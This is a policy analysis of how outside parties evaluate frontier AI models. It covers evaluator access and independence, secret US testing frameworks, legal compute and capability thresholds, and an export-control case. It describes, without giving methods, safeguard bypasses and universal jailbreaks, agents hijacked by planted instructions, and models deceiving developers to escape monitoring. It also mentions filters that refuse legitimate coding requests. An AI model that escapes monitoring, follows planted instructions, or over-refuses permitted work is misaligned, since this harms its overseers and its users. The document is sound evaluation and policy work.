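Developers also have security reasons to limit access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written for the British defence think tank RUSI, lists seven risks. An outsider might steal the model, reconstruct its capabilities, tamper with it or find ways past its safeguards. Somebody might also expose secrets by accident, lose control of a password or key, or keep access after the evaluation has ended.

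The RUSI matrix rates the severity of these seven risks for each of six types of access, which range from sending queries to using the company's computing infrastructure. It covers only closed models. The ratings come mainly from workshops and consultations with 39 experts, so they reflect informed opinion, not measured frequencies. Google supported the work, and developers have an interest in how evaluators perceive these dangers. The matrix is still more useful than a general argument about openness and security, because developers and evaluators can use it to agree on a precaution for each risk. For example, an account that expires automatically prevents access from outlasting the evaluation, but it doesn't stop an evaluator from copying a document by hand.

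Even limited access can leak trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues cite research by Nicholas Carlini and others that used log-probabilities to infer hidden details of a model's design. For example, a model might calculate scores for the 100,000 tokens in its vocabulary from an internal list of 8,000 numbers. An outsider can collect any number of these sets of scores, but at most 8,000 sets will be independent, and the rest will be combinations of those. Counting the independent sets reveals the length of the internal list, which indicates the model's size.

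Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that in March 2026 attackers stole one of its keys for querying public models and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security. The theft could have done much more harm if the key had given access to an unreleased model without safeguards.

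Charnock and colleagues think that developers can probably manage such risks with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, logs of everything an evaluator opens, and rooms where visitors can read documents but not remove them. These methods suit documents and interviews well but are less reassuring for weights, since a company cannot recall a stolen copy. It is also hard to stop an evaluator who works for several developers from unintentionally carrying know-how between them.

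### Computing on data without obtaining a copy

Some of this conflict disappears if the evaluator can get an answer without seeing the data behind it. One way to do this is with PySyft, free software from the non-profit OpenMined. The AI company keeps the real data on its own server and gives the evaluator mock data in the same format. The evaluator writes an analysis, tests it on the mock data and submits the code. The company checks that the code would not reveal anything it shouldn't, runs it on the real data and returns only the result.

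For example, an evaluator could use this to count how many benchmark questions appear in a model's training data, without reading the data. The company would not have to hand over its most valuable records, and the evaluator would not have to rely solely on the company's word that it had checked.

The results themselves can leak information. Suppose an evaluator learns that 100 employees send an average of 50 requests a day to an internal model, and that the average without one employee is 49. The total is 5,000 for all 100 and 4,851 for the other 99, so that employee sends 149. Companies can guard against this by refusing very similar queries or by adding a little random noise to each answer, though the noise makes the answers less precise.

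PySyft's review process protects the company better than it protects the evaluator, who still has to trust that the company ran the approved code on complete and genuine data. Secure enclaves, which are sealed-off areas of a computer chip, can certify which code ran. Zero-knowledge proofs go further by letting a company prove mathematically that it performed a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs. But neither can show that the company supplied all the relevant data. Charnock and colleagues add that such tools need to handle large computations more efficiently and that enclaves still require all parties to be online at once.

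Tools like these could have made METR's assessment easier to check. A second evaluator could have run its own analysis on the redacted training metrics, with different assumptions, and published only its estimate of acceleration. If several teams had reached estimates near two, readers would have had less need to rely on METR's judgement. The tools would not have worked for the interviews, because an evaluator has to hear what a researcher says to decide what to ask next.

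## Who controls the evaluation and who sees the results

An evaluator can have deep access to a company's work without being independent of the company. METR spent weeks studying Anthropic's research from the inside, but Anthropic decided how much of the evidence METR could publish. An evaluator may be able to do only one of the four things that matter here: choose what to test, run the test, publish the result and repeat the test.

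An evaluator who can't choose the questions may end up with accurate answers to unimportant ones. If another team runs the test, the evaluator has to trust that team's harness, budget and scoring. If the evaluator can't repeat the test, the result applies to one version of the system and may no longer hold after the next update.

A developer's control over publication may do the most damage, because readers can't see that results are missing. Suppose an outside team has a 50% chance of breaking a model's safeguards, and the developer commissions five independent tests and publishes only the results it likes. The chance that at least one team fails to break the safeguards, giving the developer a clean report to publish, is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%.

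*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) counts an evaluation as independent only if the evaluators can use their own judgement and report their findings without undue influence, whether from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers and model access. Evaluators also need the means to run and repeat tests, and an institution that lasts long enough to keep doing so.

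### How dependence on developers can bias findings

Most evaluators need something from the companies they test, such as early access to a model, free credits to run it or a fee. A company can benefit from this dependence without censoring anyone. Adan and colleagues draw on Meredith Whittaker's account of "structural capture", in which researchers who rely on industry resources feel pressure to avoid findings that might jeopardize their future access.

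Choosing which evaluators to invite back can bias results even if no evaluator feels any pressure. Suppose ten laboratories test the same safeguards with methods of varying strength and find an average failure rate of 20%, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The developer then invites back only the five with the lowest figures. Those five average about 17%, and because the differences come from their methods, they will report about 17% next time too. The published failure rate falls although the safeguards are no better and every laboratory has been honest.

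Nobody outside the companies knows how often this happens, since the contracts are private. The published terms of research credit programmes would at least allow it. Adan and colleagues checked the programmes that African evaluators had used and found that none renews automatically, so each extension requires a new application. The commercial programmes also do not disclose what limits, if any, they place on publishing results.

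Uhura, a benchmark in six African languages, shows how close the ties between evaluators and AI companies can be. The African research community Masakhane designed it and used it to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI supplied free credits and employed several of the benchmark's authors. Adan and colleagues report no interference, and the team published independently. But the team could not have continued testing if the companies had withdrawn access.

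One remedy, proposed in Tech Policy Press, is for the leading AI companies to pay into a common fund for assessments, because charitable funding is unpredictable and too small. An evaluator paid from the fund would depend less on any one company. However, the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, would bring together the founding members and provide the first money. If the companies also chose the evaluators, the industry as a whole could favour lenient ones. The fund would not guarantee evaluators access either. The Frontier Model Forum describes outside assessment as something developers use "where appropriate", which leaves the decision to them.

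### AEF-1 and legal protection

AEF-1, a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, evaluators need at least open-ended query access to the system, and ideally access to its internals. They also need enough computing power to explore and refine their tests, and enough time to be thorough. They must be free to decide the scope, the methods and how to present the results, and must be open about their methods.

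An official can use these conditions as a checklist and ask, for example, whether Apollo's three days with GPT-6 Astra were enough. But AEF-1 covers one evaluation at a time, so a team could meet every condition and still have no right to test the next model. AEF-1 is also demanding. Adan and colleagues could check the conditions for an African evaluator in eight African projects, and none of the eight documented all of them. The researchers add that few academic evaluations anywhere would.

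Agreed conditions are little help to researchers who test a product without an invitation. To find out whether a safeguard works, they have to act as an attacker would, which may break the product's terms of use. They risk losing their accounts or receiving legal threats. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports that experts at a workshop held by Stanford, MIT and Princeton highlighted the need for legal protection.

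The usual proposal is a safe harbour, a company's promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith. But criminals can also claim to be researchers, and rules about conduct are easier to apply than rules about motive. A company could check, for instance, whether the person reported the flaw privately and deleted any dangerous output. Without a safe harbour, cautious researchers will probably avoid the most sensitive tests, and the public record will not show which ones.

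### Kenya's role in the joint tests

In a November 2026 study, Adan and colleagues examined twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. They recorded who designed each evaluation and who controlled the computers, data, money and model access behind it. Only two projects reached a high level of independence. In one, Sunbird AI in Uganda measured how much data speech recognition needs in two African languages, using about 20 hours of processor time paid for by a foundation. In the other, a South African university team used its own hardware and some paid cloud services to build SAfriSenti, a collection of more than 115,000 tweets for testing whether models can recognise sentiment.

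Both were cheap, so independence need not cost much for a narrow question. Teams that designed their own tests but ran them on companies' credits were only partly independent. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. They also treat grant money as the evaluator's own, although a foundation can decline to renew a grant just as a company can decline to renew credits. The distinction is still reasonable, since the foundation did not make the models being tested.

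None of the twelve projects documented access to a model before its release. Their findings could inform users and later developers, but came too late to affect the release decisions.

The same study covers three joint tests by the international network of government evaluators, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026). Kenya is its only African member. In the February 2025 exercise, Singapore's institute ran two open-weight models in ten languages on its own platform, while Kenya's institute judged the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis of them.

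Kenya did more in the July 2025 exercise, which tested AI agents. It built ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. Apart from the two leaders, Singapore and the United Kingdom, only one other institute contributed new tasks. But Singapore ran the Kenyan tasks and supplied the guides for scoring them. Of the four non-leading institutes that contributed substantially to the design, only Kenya's has no record of running a model.

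Kenya therefore helped choose what to test but did not run the test. Staff from its institute co-authored the published report, but nothing on record gives the institute a right to repeat the work. If an update made a chatbot much better at writing fraudulent messages in Kiswahili, the institute would know how to write a test for it. It has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but the public record shows no dedicated computing power to run the test.

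The division of work may also affect accuracy. In the agent exercise, language models did some of the scoring and disagreed with human reviewers 15% to 41% of the time, depending on the scoring model. In most risk categories, disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The people best placed to notice the errors had little control over the scoring, though Adan and colleagues can't show that a different division of work would have prevented them.

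Money alone does not explain who runs the models, since Canada, a rich country, also has no record of running one in any of the three exercises. Both countries may have preferred to specialise in other work, and the published reports may describe the leaders in more detail than the other participants. Adan and colleagues recommend giving every participant direct access to the models and at least one part of the exercise to lead. Providing access to open-weight models mainly requires paying for computers, while access to closed models would require the developers' agreement.

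### The halt to American publication

Government institutes depend less on companies for money, but they answer to politicians. In June 2026, Trump administration officials told CAISI (since renamed CAISSI) to stop publishing reports on its model reviews while the administration put a new executive order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports this from a *Wall Street Journal* story with unnamed sources, and names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials. CAISI was to continue testing models and working with other agencies.

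According to the *Journal*, the instruction came amid growing concern that people could misuse models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The White House did not publicly defend the instruction on those grounds. Its spokeswoman said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI programme.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a letter on 30 June, which his office published in full in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). Budd argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's reports of security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe products. He also supported a role for the National Security Agency (NSA) and asked for publication only "to the extent possible". The letter leaves open the difficult question of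 which findings should stay secret.

The Associated Press's November report that the centre had stopped publishing its research was too broad, because CAISI dated its assessment of GLM-5.2 after the June instruction, and NIST has since listed an item on GLM-5.3 and draft guidance on measuring uplift. The later model reviews that remain public concern Chinese models. This may not be a deliberate attempt to protect American companies, since CAISI can download and test open-weight models without permission but needs agreements with American developers for early access to theirs. Still, if a government publishes the weaknesses of foreign models and withholds those of domestic ones, buyers will get a lopsided picture even when every report is accurate.

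ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, also raises a concern about political control. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said the White House had recently asked the centre's leaders to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that officials could alter or tone down findings to suit the industry, while others think closer ties could bring the centre more influence and money. The story gives no example of an altered finding, but outsiders would be unlikely to spot one because so few reports are public.

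### The unpublished testing framework

The new executive order called for a voluntary scheme under which companies give the government early access to their models. On 3 August the White House said the framework for the scheme was finished. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the tests and thresholds were classified and that the framework itself was unclassified but not public. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, so companies covered by the framework had seen at least a version of it before the public had.

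*Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right urged the White House to release its AI framework. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), the organisation argues that the executive branch can now influence which products companies release and which customers get them, without disclosing its rules or their legal basis.

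The government released 132 pages in September, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) found that they revealed very little. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request, and on 30 October the government refused to release any part of the 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) uses the government's index to describe the records, which include the seven-page framework and a draft of the executive order. In the other 28, the government told AI companies which "trusted partners" could use a model before its release. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government refused despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

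The government cited several exemptions in refusing to release the framework, including one that applies only to classified information. This is hard to reconcile with Constantin's report that the framework was not classified. The government may have classified it later, or the final text may repeat classified thresholds. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal by early November.

### What secrecy protects and what it costs

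There are good reasons to keep parts of a test secret. A detailed account of a successful jailbreak can teach others to repeat it. Published questions can end up in training data and inflate later scores. A developer that knows the exact threshold for government attention could aim just below it. Even a list of trusted partners could help thieves, because it shows which firms have access to unreleased models.

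Outsiders cannot find mistakes in a classified test. Suppose a classified hacking test has 50 tasks, and the government looks more closely at any model that scores at least 70%. Ten of the tasks have faults that make them impossible. A model that solves 80% of the working tasks gets 32 out of 50, or 64%, so the government overlooks it. The transcripts might reveal the faults, but only people with clearance can read them. Public evaluations do get this scrutiny. Fithian could question how METR's time horizons treat difficulty because the data were available to reanalyse.

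The Federation of American Scientists adds that under the American scheme, the director of the NSA both sets the standard for a "covered" model and decides whether a model meets it. A mistake in the standard would therefore affect the decision, with no outside expert to catch it.

The arguments for secrecy mostly concern test questions, attack methods and thresholds. They are much weaker for a model's score, its margin of error, the number of tasks, the budget and the checks for cheating. Criminals can use a bare score to choose which model to try, but they can find that out for themselves once the model is on sale, so the government could wait until release to publish the score. UK AISI has already reported finding universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, without revealing the jailbreaks.

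DualChem is an even closer precedent. As FedScoop reported in October, Scale AI published the benchmark through its partnership with CAISSI, months after the instruction to stop publishing model reviews. Its questions remain private, but anyone can read the models' results. The same arrangement could probably work for at least some of the government's own hacking tests.

### Proposed middle courses

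The Federation of American Scientists wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors. These laboratories, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, work for the government under long-term contracts. They already have secure buildings and staff who can do the tests. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they would not rely on money from the developers they assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

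A second team could well find the ten broken tasks in the example above, but its work would use up some of the 30 days the government may have a model before the model is first released to trusted partners. The bigger weakness is that the centres depend on government funding, so they would be much less independent of the officials whose tests they were checking than of developers. Unless they could publish at least a summary, the public would have to trust two secret assessments instead of one. The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, which would let outsiders judge part of the process without seeing any test.

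NIST has started a platform that tests AI models on data their developers cannot see. According to its road map for the AI Technology Evaluation programme (NIST, 2026), organisations provide a dataset and a task, developers submit models, and NIST runs the tests. NIST plans a public leaderboard showing each model's scores and their uncertainty.

The platform is still very small. It opened in July 2026 with results from one model on three tests, covering quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomics data and events in videos. Participation is voluntary, so a developer that expects a poor result can decline to take part. NIST's *FAQs* warn against expecting scores to carry over to new data and tasks. None of the three tests measures whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, though the same method could be used to test that if developers agreed to participate.

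Holding back test data also prevents outsiders from checking the questions. NIST could reduce this problem by publishing a random sample after each round and replacing those questions. If 10% of a large test were faulty, a sample of 30 would have about a 96% chance of including at least one faulty question, though reviewers would still have to recognise the fault.

### The capacity and powers of public institutes

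UK AISI publishes much more than its American counterpart now does. It has released trend reports, studies with detailed methods, software that other evaluators can use, and an Engineering Playbook, and it helped produce the international network's first guide to good practice. But some of its most important findings, including those on GPT-6 Astra's attacks on open-source projects, reached the public through OpenAI's system cards. A system card gives the developer's account of the findings, which is less satisfactory than a separate report from the institute.

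CAISSI also has far less money than UK AISI. The Associated Press puts its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, which would therefore be roughly $80 million. If each employee cost $250,000 a year, including computing, those budgets would pay for 40 and 320 people. These hypothetical staff numbers give an idea of how many models each institute could test in depth. CAISSI has also lacked stable leadership. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, the next one resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now fills in. OpenAI, whose models CAISSI tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

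Neither the American CAISI nor the UK AISI can compel a developer to hand over a model. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that CAISI had reached agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and had renegotiated those with OpenAI and Anthropic. CAISI describes itself as the industry's main point of contact in government for testing, so it has to stay on good terms with the companies whose products it assesses. UK AISI also relies on cooperation, because no British law obliges developers to give it access.

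The European Commission is in a stronger legal position. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, welcomed draft rules that set out the Commission's powers when it evaluates general-purpose models. Under the draft, the Commission could ask for the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model and every level of access the developer gives its own employees. An evaluator with these powers could return after an unfavourable report without another invitation, but it would still need enough skilled people to use the access.

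## How measurements enter laws and government decisions

Governments use measurements of AI systems to decide whether a legal duty applies, to check that a developer has met one, to compare products before buying them or warning the public, and to track how fast the technology is changing. Each use has different requirements. A rough figure is enough to decide whether a duty applies if the model is far from the legal threshold. Products being compared must be tested under the same conditions, although it does little harm if all the scores are too low by the same amount. Tracking change requires using the same method for years.

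### Training compute as a trigger

The simplest trigger for a legal duty is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. A standard estimate is:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

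The EU AI Act's *Article 51* presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high impact capabilities" and classes it as posing systemic risk, which brings extra duties. California's threshold is ten times as high. Its frontier AI law, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). The training compute of the model in the example is 3.6 times the European threshold but only 36% of the Californian one.

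Compute has a practical advantage over any test of ability because a developer can estimate it before training starts and so knows which duties to prepare for. Tests can't be run until the model exists. LawAI, a legal research group, calls compute thresholds an excellent first filter and considers capability evaluations a promising complement.

But compute is becoming a weaker guide to what a model can do. Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of training, so a model trained with 10²⁵ operations today is much more capable than one trained with the same number in 2023. They can also train a small model on text written by a large one. Training a model with 20 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations by the formula, far below both thresholds, yet the small model may pick up much of the large model's skill. California's definition counts fine-tuning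 and reinforcement learning but does not mention the computing another model uses to write training text. Neither threshold counts the computing a model uses after release, although UK AISI found that a larger token budget alone can make a model much better at hacking.

Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed the European threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the European Commission to update the threshold, which it can do without new legislation, but it had not committed to doing so. According to MLex, a regulatory news service, France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare local firms. Raising it would exempt many unremarkable models from the extra duties, but it would also exempt more small, efficient models that can do as much as the large ones.

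Outsiders can check compute only in part. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can count its parameters and see how many it uses for each token, which in many large models is only a fraction of the total. If the 400-billion-parameter model used only 40 billion for each token, its training compute would fall to 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, below the European threshold. The number of training tokens usually comes from the developer. For a closed model, outsiders have to guess both figures.

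A rough estimate may still be enough to show which legal thresholds a model crosses. Suppose an outsider knows that a model uses all of its 400 billion parameters, but knows only that it trained on between 5 and 20 trillion tokens. Its training compute is then between 1.2 × 10²⁵ and 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations, and that whole range is above the European threshold and below the Californian one. If the model had 100 billion parameters, the range would be 3 × 10²⁴ to 1.2 × 10²⁵, which spans the European threshold, so only the developer could say whether the European duties applied.

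SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend every year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions. The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can verify that it does. These two criteria favor different measures. Compute gives developers early notice but is hard for outsiders to verify. Outsiders can rerun a capability test if they can get the model, but the result comes too late for developers to plan around.

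### Capability as a trigger

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, uses measured hacking ability to determine which AI models count as "covered frontier models". The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for testing models' advanced cyber capabilities and to set the threshold for coverage. The NSA director decides which models meet the threshold, after consulting other officials.

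Developers can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order says that its section on this process does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have imposed such requirements without a supporting statute.

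A hacking test measures something much closer to the danger than compute does, but the government needs the model before it can tell whether the model is covered. A developer who suspects that a model would pass the threshold can choose not to ask whether it is covered. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, if officials define covered models too narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks. The order allows up to thirty days for review, which is generous by current standards, but it does not guarantee the full thirty.

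The public cannot tell how large the gaps are because the government has kept the framework secret. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency's deputy director did not name the participating companies.

The EU AI Act can cover a model based on its capabilities as well as its compute. Under the wording in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, the Act covers any model that appropriate technical evaluations, including benchmarks, show to have high-impact capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. An outside measurement could therefore bring a small, efficient model under the European rules, whereas SB 53 covers no model below 10²⁶ operations, however capable.

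### Deciding near a threshold

Suppose a law restricts any model whose true score on a hacking test is above 50. A model scores 46, with a standard error of 5, so the threshold is 0.8 standard errors above its score. If officials had no prior reason to expect one true score more than another (a "flat prior") and the measurement error is normally distributed, there is about a 21% chance that the true score is above 50.

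Whether officials should clear the model depends on the cost of each mistake. Let *M* be the cost of clearing a model that is over the threshold (a miss) and *F* the cost of restricting one that is under it (a false alarm). If *p* is the chance that the model is over, clearing it has an expected cost of *pM*, and restricting it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*. Restricting is cheaper when:

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

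With a standard error of 5, this gives the following cut-offs:

| Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Restrict if the chance of being over exceeds | Restrict at measured scores above |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 50 |
| 4 times | 20% | 45.8 |
| 9 times | 10% | 43.6 |
| 99 times | 1% | 38.4 |

The distance between 50 and the cut-off is the safety margin. For the model that scored 46, officials should prefer the restriction if they think a miss would be more than about 3.7 times as bad as a false alarm. An evaluator can supply the 21%, but elected officials should decide how to weigh a possible cyberattack against the loss of a useful product.

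More precise measurement allows a smaller margin. Four times as many independent tasks would halve the standard error to 2.5. If officials treat a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off would then rise from 43.6 to 46.8, and they could clear a model that still scored 46. A developer with a valuable product might find the extra tasks well worth paying for.

The calculation covers only random error, but capability scores also tend to be too low. If officials believed that better elicitation would add 3 points, the estimate would become 49 and the chance of being over the threshold would double to about 42%. Earlier evidence can also lower the chance. If similar models had led officials to expect a score of about 40, give or take 5, combining that with the measured 46 would give an estimate of 43 and reduce the chance to about 2%. If a rule specifies a threshold without saying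 how to handle elicitation and earlier evidence, there can be a lot of disagreement about whether a model is over it.

Anthropic built a safety margin into the filters on its Fable 5 model. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company set them to block many hacking-related requests that were probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. As a result, the filters also refuse some legitimate requests from programmers. When Anthropic later tightened the filters, they flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

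### What developers have to show

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives developers a way to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Signatories agree to evaluate the riskiest models rigorously, including a serious effort at elicitation. They also agree to have qualified independent evaluators test these models, unless the developer has already shown a similar model to be safe or cannot find a suitable evaluator. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they have to leave a safety margin for weak elicitation, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail.

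The Code does not specify the size of the margin. One signatory could choose the equivalent of 1 point in the example above and another could choose 10, but each would have to persuade the Commission that its choice was appropriate. A developer that gives evaluators little access should need a wider margin. Charnock and colleagues argue that deeper access and more time would reduce both false alarms and misses, because evaluators could rerun tests and would know more about what they were testing.

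California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires less. Developers above the compute threshold with annual revenue over $500 million must publish and follow a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including how they use third parties. The law defines catastrophic risks as risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. With each new model, these developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, the results and how much third-party evaluators were involved.

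A developer could comply by stating that no third party was involved. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee later noted that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that a company could announce that it does essentially nothing about these risks because it thinks they are unimportant. The committee also described earlier amendments to the bill that required annual third-party audits from 2030, to give the new auditing industry time to grow, but the final law omitted this requirement.

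SB 53 gives outside results some legal weight. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer's summary called a model's safeguards strong after an evaluator had sent the developer a report of a universal jailbreak, that report could be evidence against the developer. The law accepts as a defence that the developer made the statement in good faith and that it was reasonable at the time. Developers can redact their own reports to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but they have to describe and justify each redaction and keep the full text for five years.

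Two of the law's definitions matter to evaluators. Giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation does not count as deploying it, so developers can arrange outside tests before release without triggering the duty to publish. Developers must also report when a model deceives them to escape monitoring in a way that raises catastrophic risk, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it. The exception is sensible because a duty to report every deception found in such tests would discourage developers from looking for it, but it also means the state may not learn of the kind of evidence on which most claims about propensity rest.

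New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation had praised the original act for requiring reasonable safety protocols, which California's SB 53 does not. The amendments replaced the original with a version much closer to SB 53. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same compute and revenue thresholds as SB 53 and the same duty to report the extent of third-party involvement.

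New York's law still differs from California's in requiring developers to describe their frameworks "in detail" and to report serious incidents within 72 hours, rather than 15 days. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that New York's financial regulator gets broad powers to make and enforce rules. The regulator could use these powers to define what counts as a detailed account of third-party testing.

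Another bill, introduced in the New York State Senate in May 2026, would require large developers to hire a third-party verifier every year. The verifier would report on whether the developer had followed its own framework and whether its redactions were lawful. Confirming that a developer followed its framework would not show that the framework was good. Checking the redactions would help with a problem exposed by METR's work at Anthropic, where readers could not tell whether the company had good reasons for what it removed.

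### Comparing products

In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation meant to warn buyers about models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker.

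The commerce secretary, whose department includes CAISI, presented the findings as proof of American dominance and of the danger of relying on foreign AI. Supporters of open-source software objected that CAISI had found weak safeguards but no hidden backdoor or data theft, and that many readers would miss the difference. That is a fair criticism of how officials presented the results, but it does not undermine the measurements. A gap of 94% to 8% is far too large to be due to chance, and a company choosing a model to read its customers' emails would want to know about the hijacking result whatever the evaluator's motives.

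The choice of tests is more open to question. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading narratives from the Chinese Communist Party about four times as often as the American models did, but it did not run a matching test for narratives that favour the American government. The result helps a buyer worried about Chinese propaganda but can't show which models are more politically slanted overall.

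*CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI also works on ways to evaluate AI systems with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies. This partnership could bring test results into purchasing decisions, but it does not show that they have determined any purchase.

### Tracking trends

Trends help governments judge how soon a rule will need changing. Suppose regulators want a compute threshold to catch every model within a factor of ten of the largest, and the largest training runs grow fourfold a year. If the threshold starts level with the largest run, the largest run will be ten times the threshold after about 20 months, and further growth will make the rule stricter than regulators intended. They could avoid this by setting a review date or tying the threshold to a published estimate of the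 largest run, although a moving threshold would make it harder for developers to plan.

State governments will soon be able to track their own trends in serious AI incidents. California must publish an annual summary of these incidents from January 2027, and New York must do so from January 2028. The numbers will be hard to interpret. An increase from 10 incidents one year to 20 the next would involve too few cases to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The count could also rise because developers got better at noticing incidents. And the definitions are narrow enough that the summary could leave out a serious theft of a model's weights, which counts only if it leads to death or injury.

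### How an outside finding led to export controls

In June 2026 an outside finding led the US government to restrict a model already on sale. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of trusted partners. Researchers at Amazon then got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from looking for. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that, according to Mayer Brown (2026), required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could access either model. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

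The government and Anthropic disagreed about what Amazon had shown. The government's position, as described by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, was that the bypass made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Anthropic called the bypass narrow and said it had revealed only a handful of minor flaws.

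Anthropic later tested its reply and found that less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to demonstrate an attack, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. This was the right comparison, because a bypass adds little danger if it yields only what attackers can get elsewhere. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and it covers only the outputs in Amazon's report, so a more determined attacker might still have got something worse with the same method. To find out, someone would have to use the bypass on much harder hacking tasks and compare the results with those of the unprotected model. Neither side has published such a test.

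Amazon was also not independent in the usual sense, because it is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. But its financial interest would more plausibly have led it to play down a flaw than to exaggerate one, which makes the finding more credible. The government may also have had more evidence than the public did.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it says blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic also says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. One measurement seems to have led to the controls, and another seems to have helped end them.

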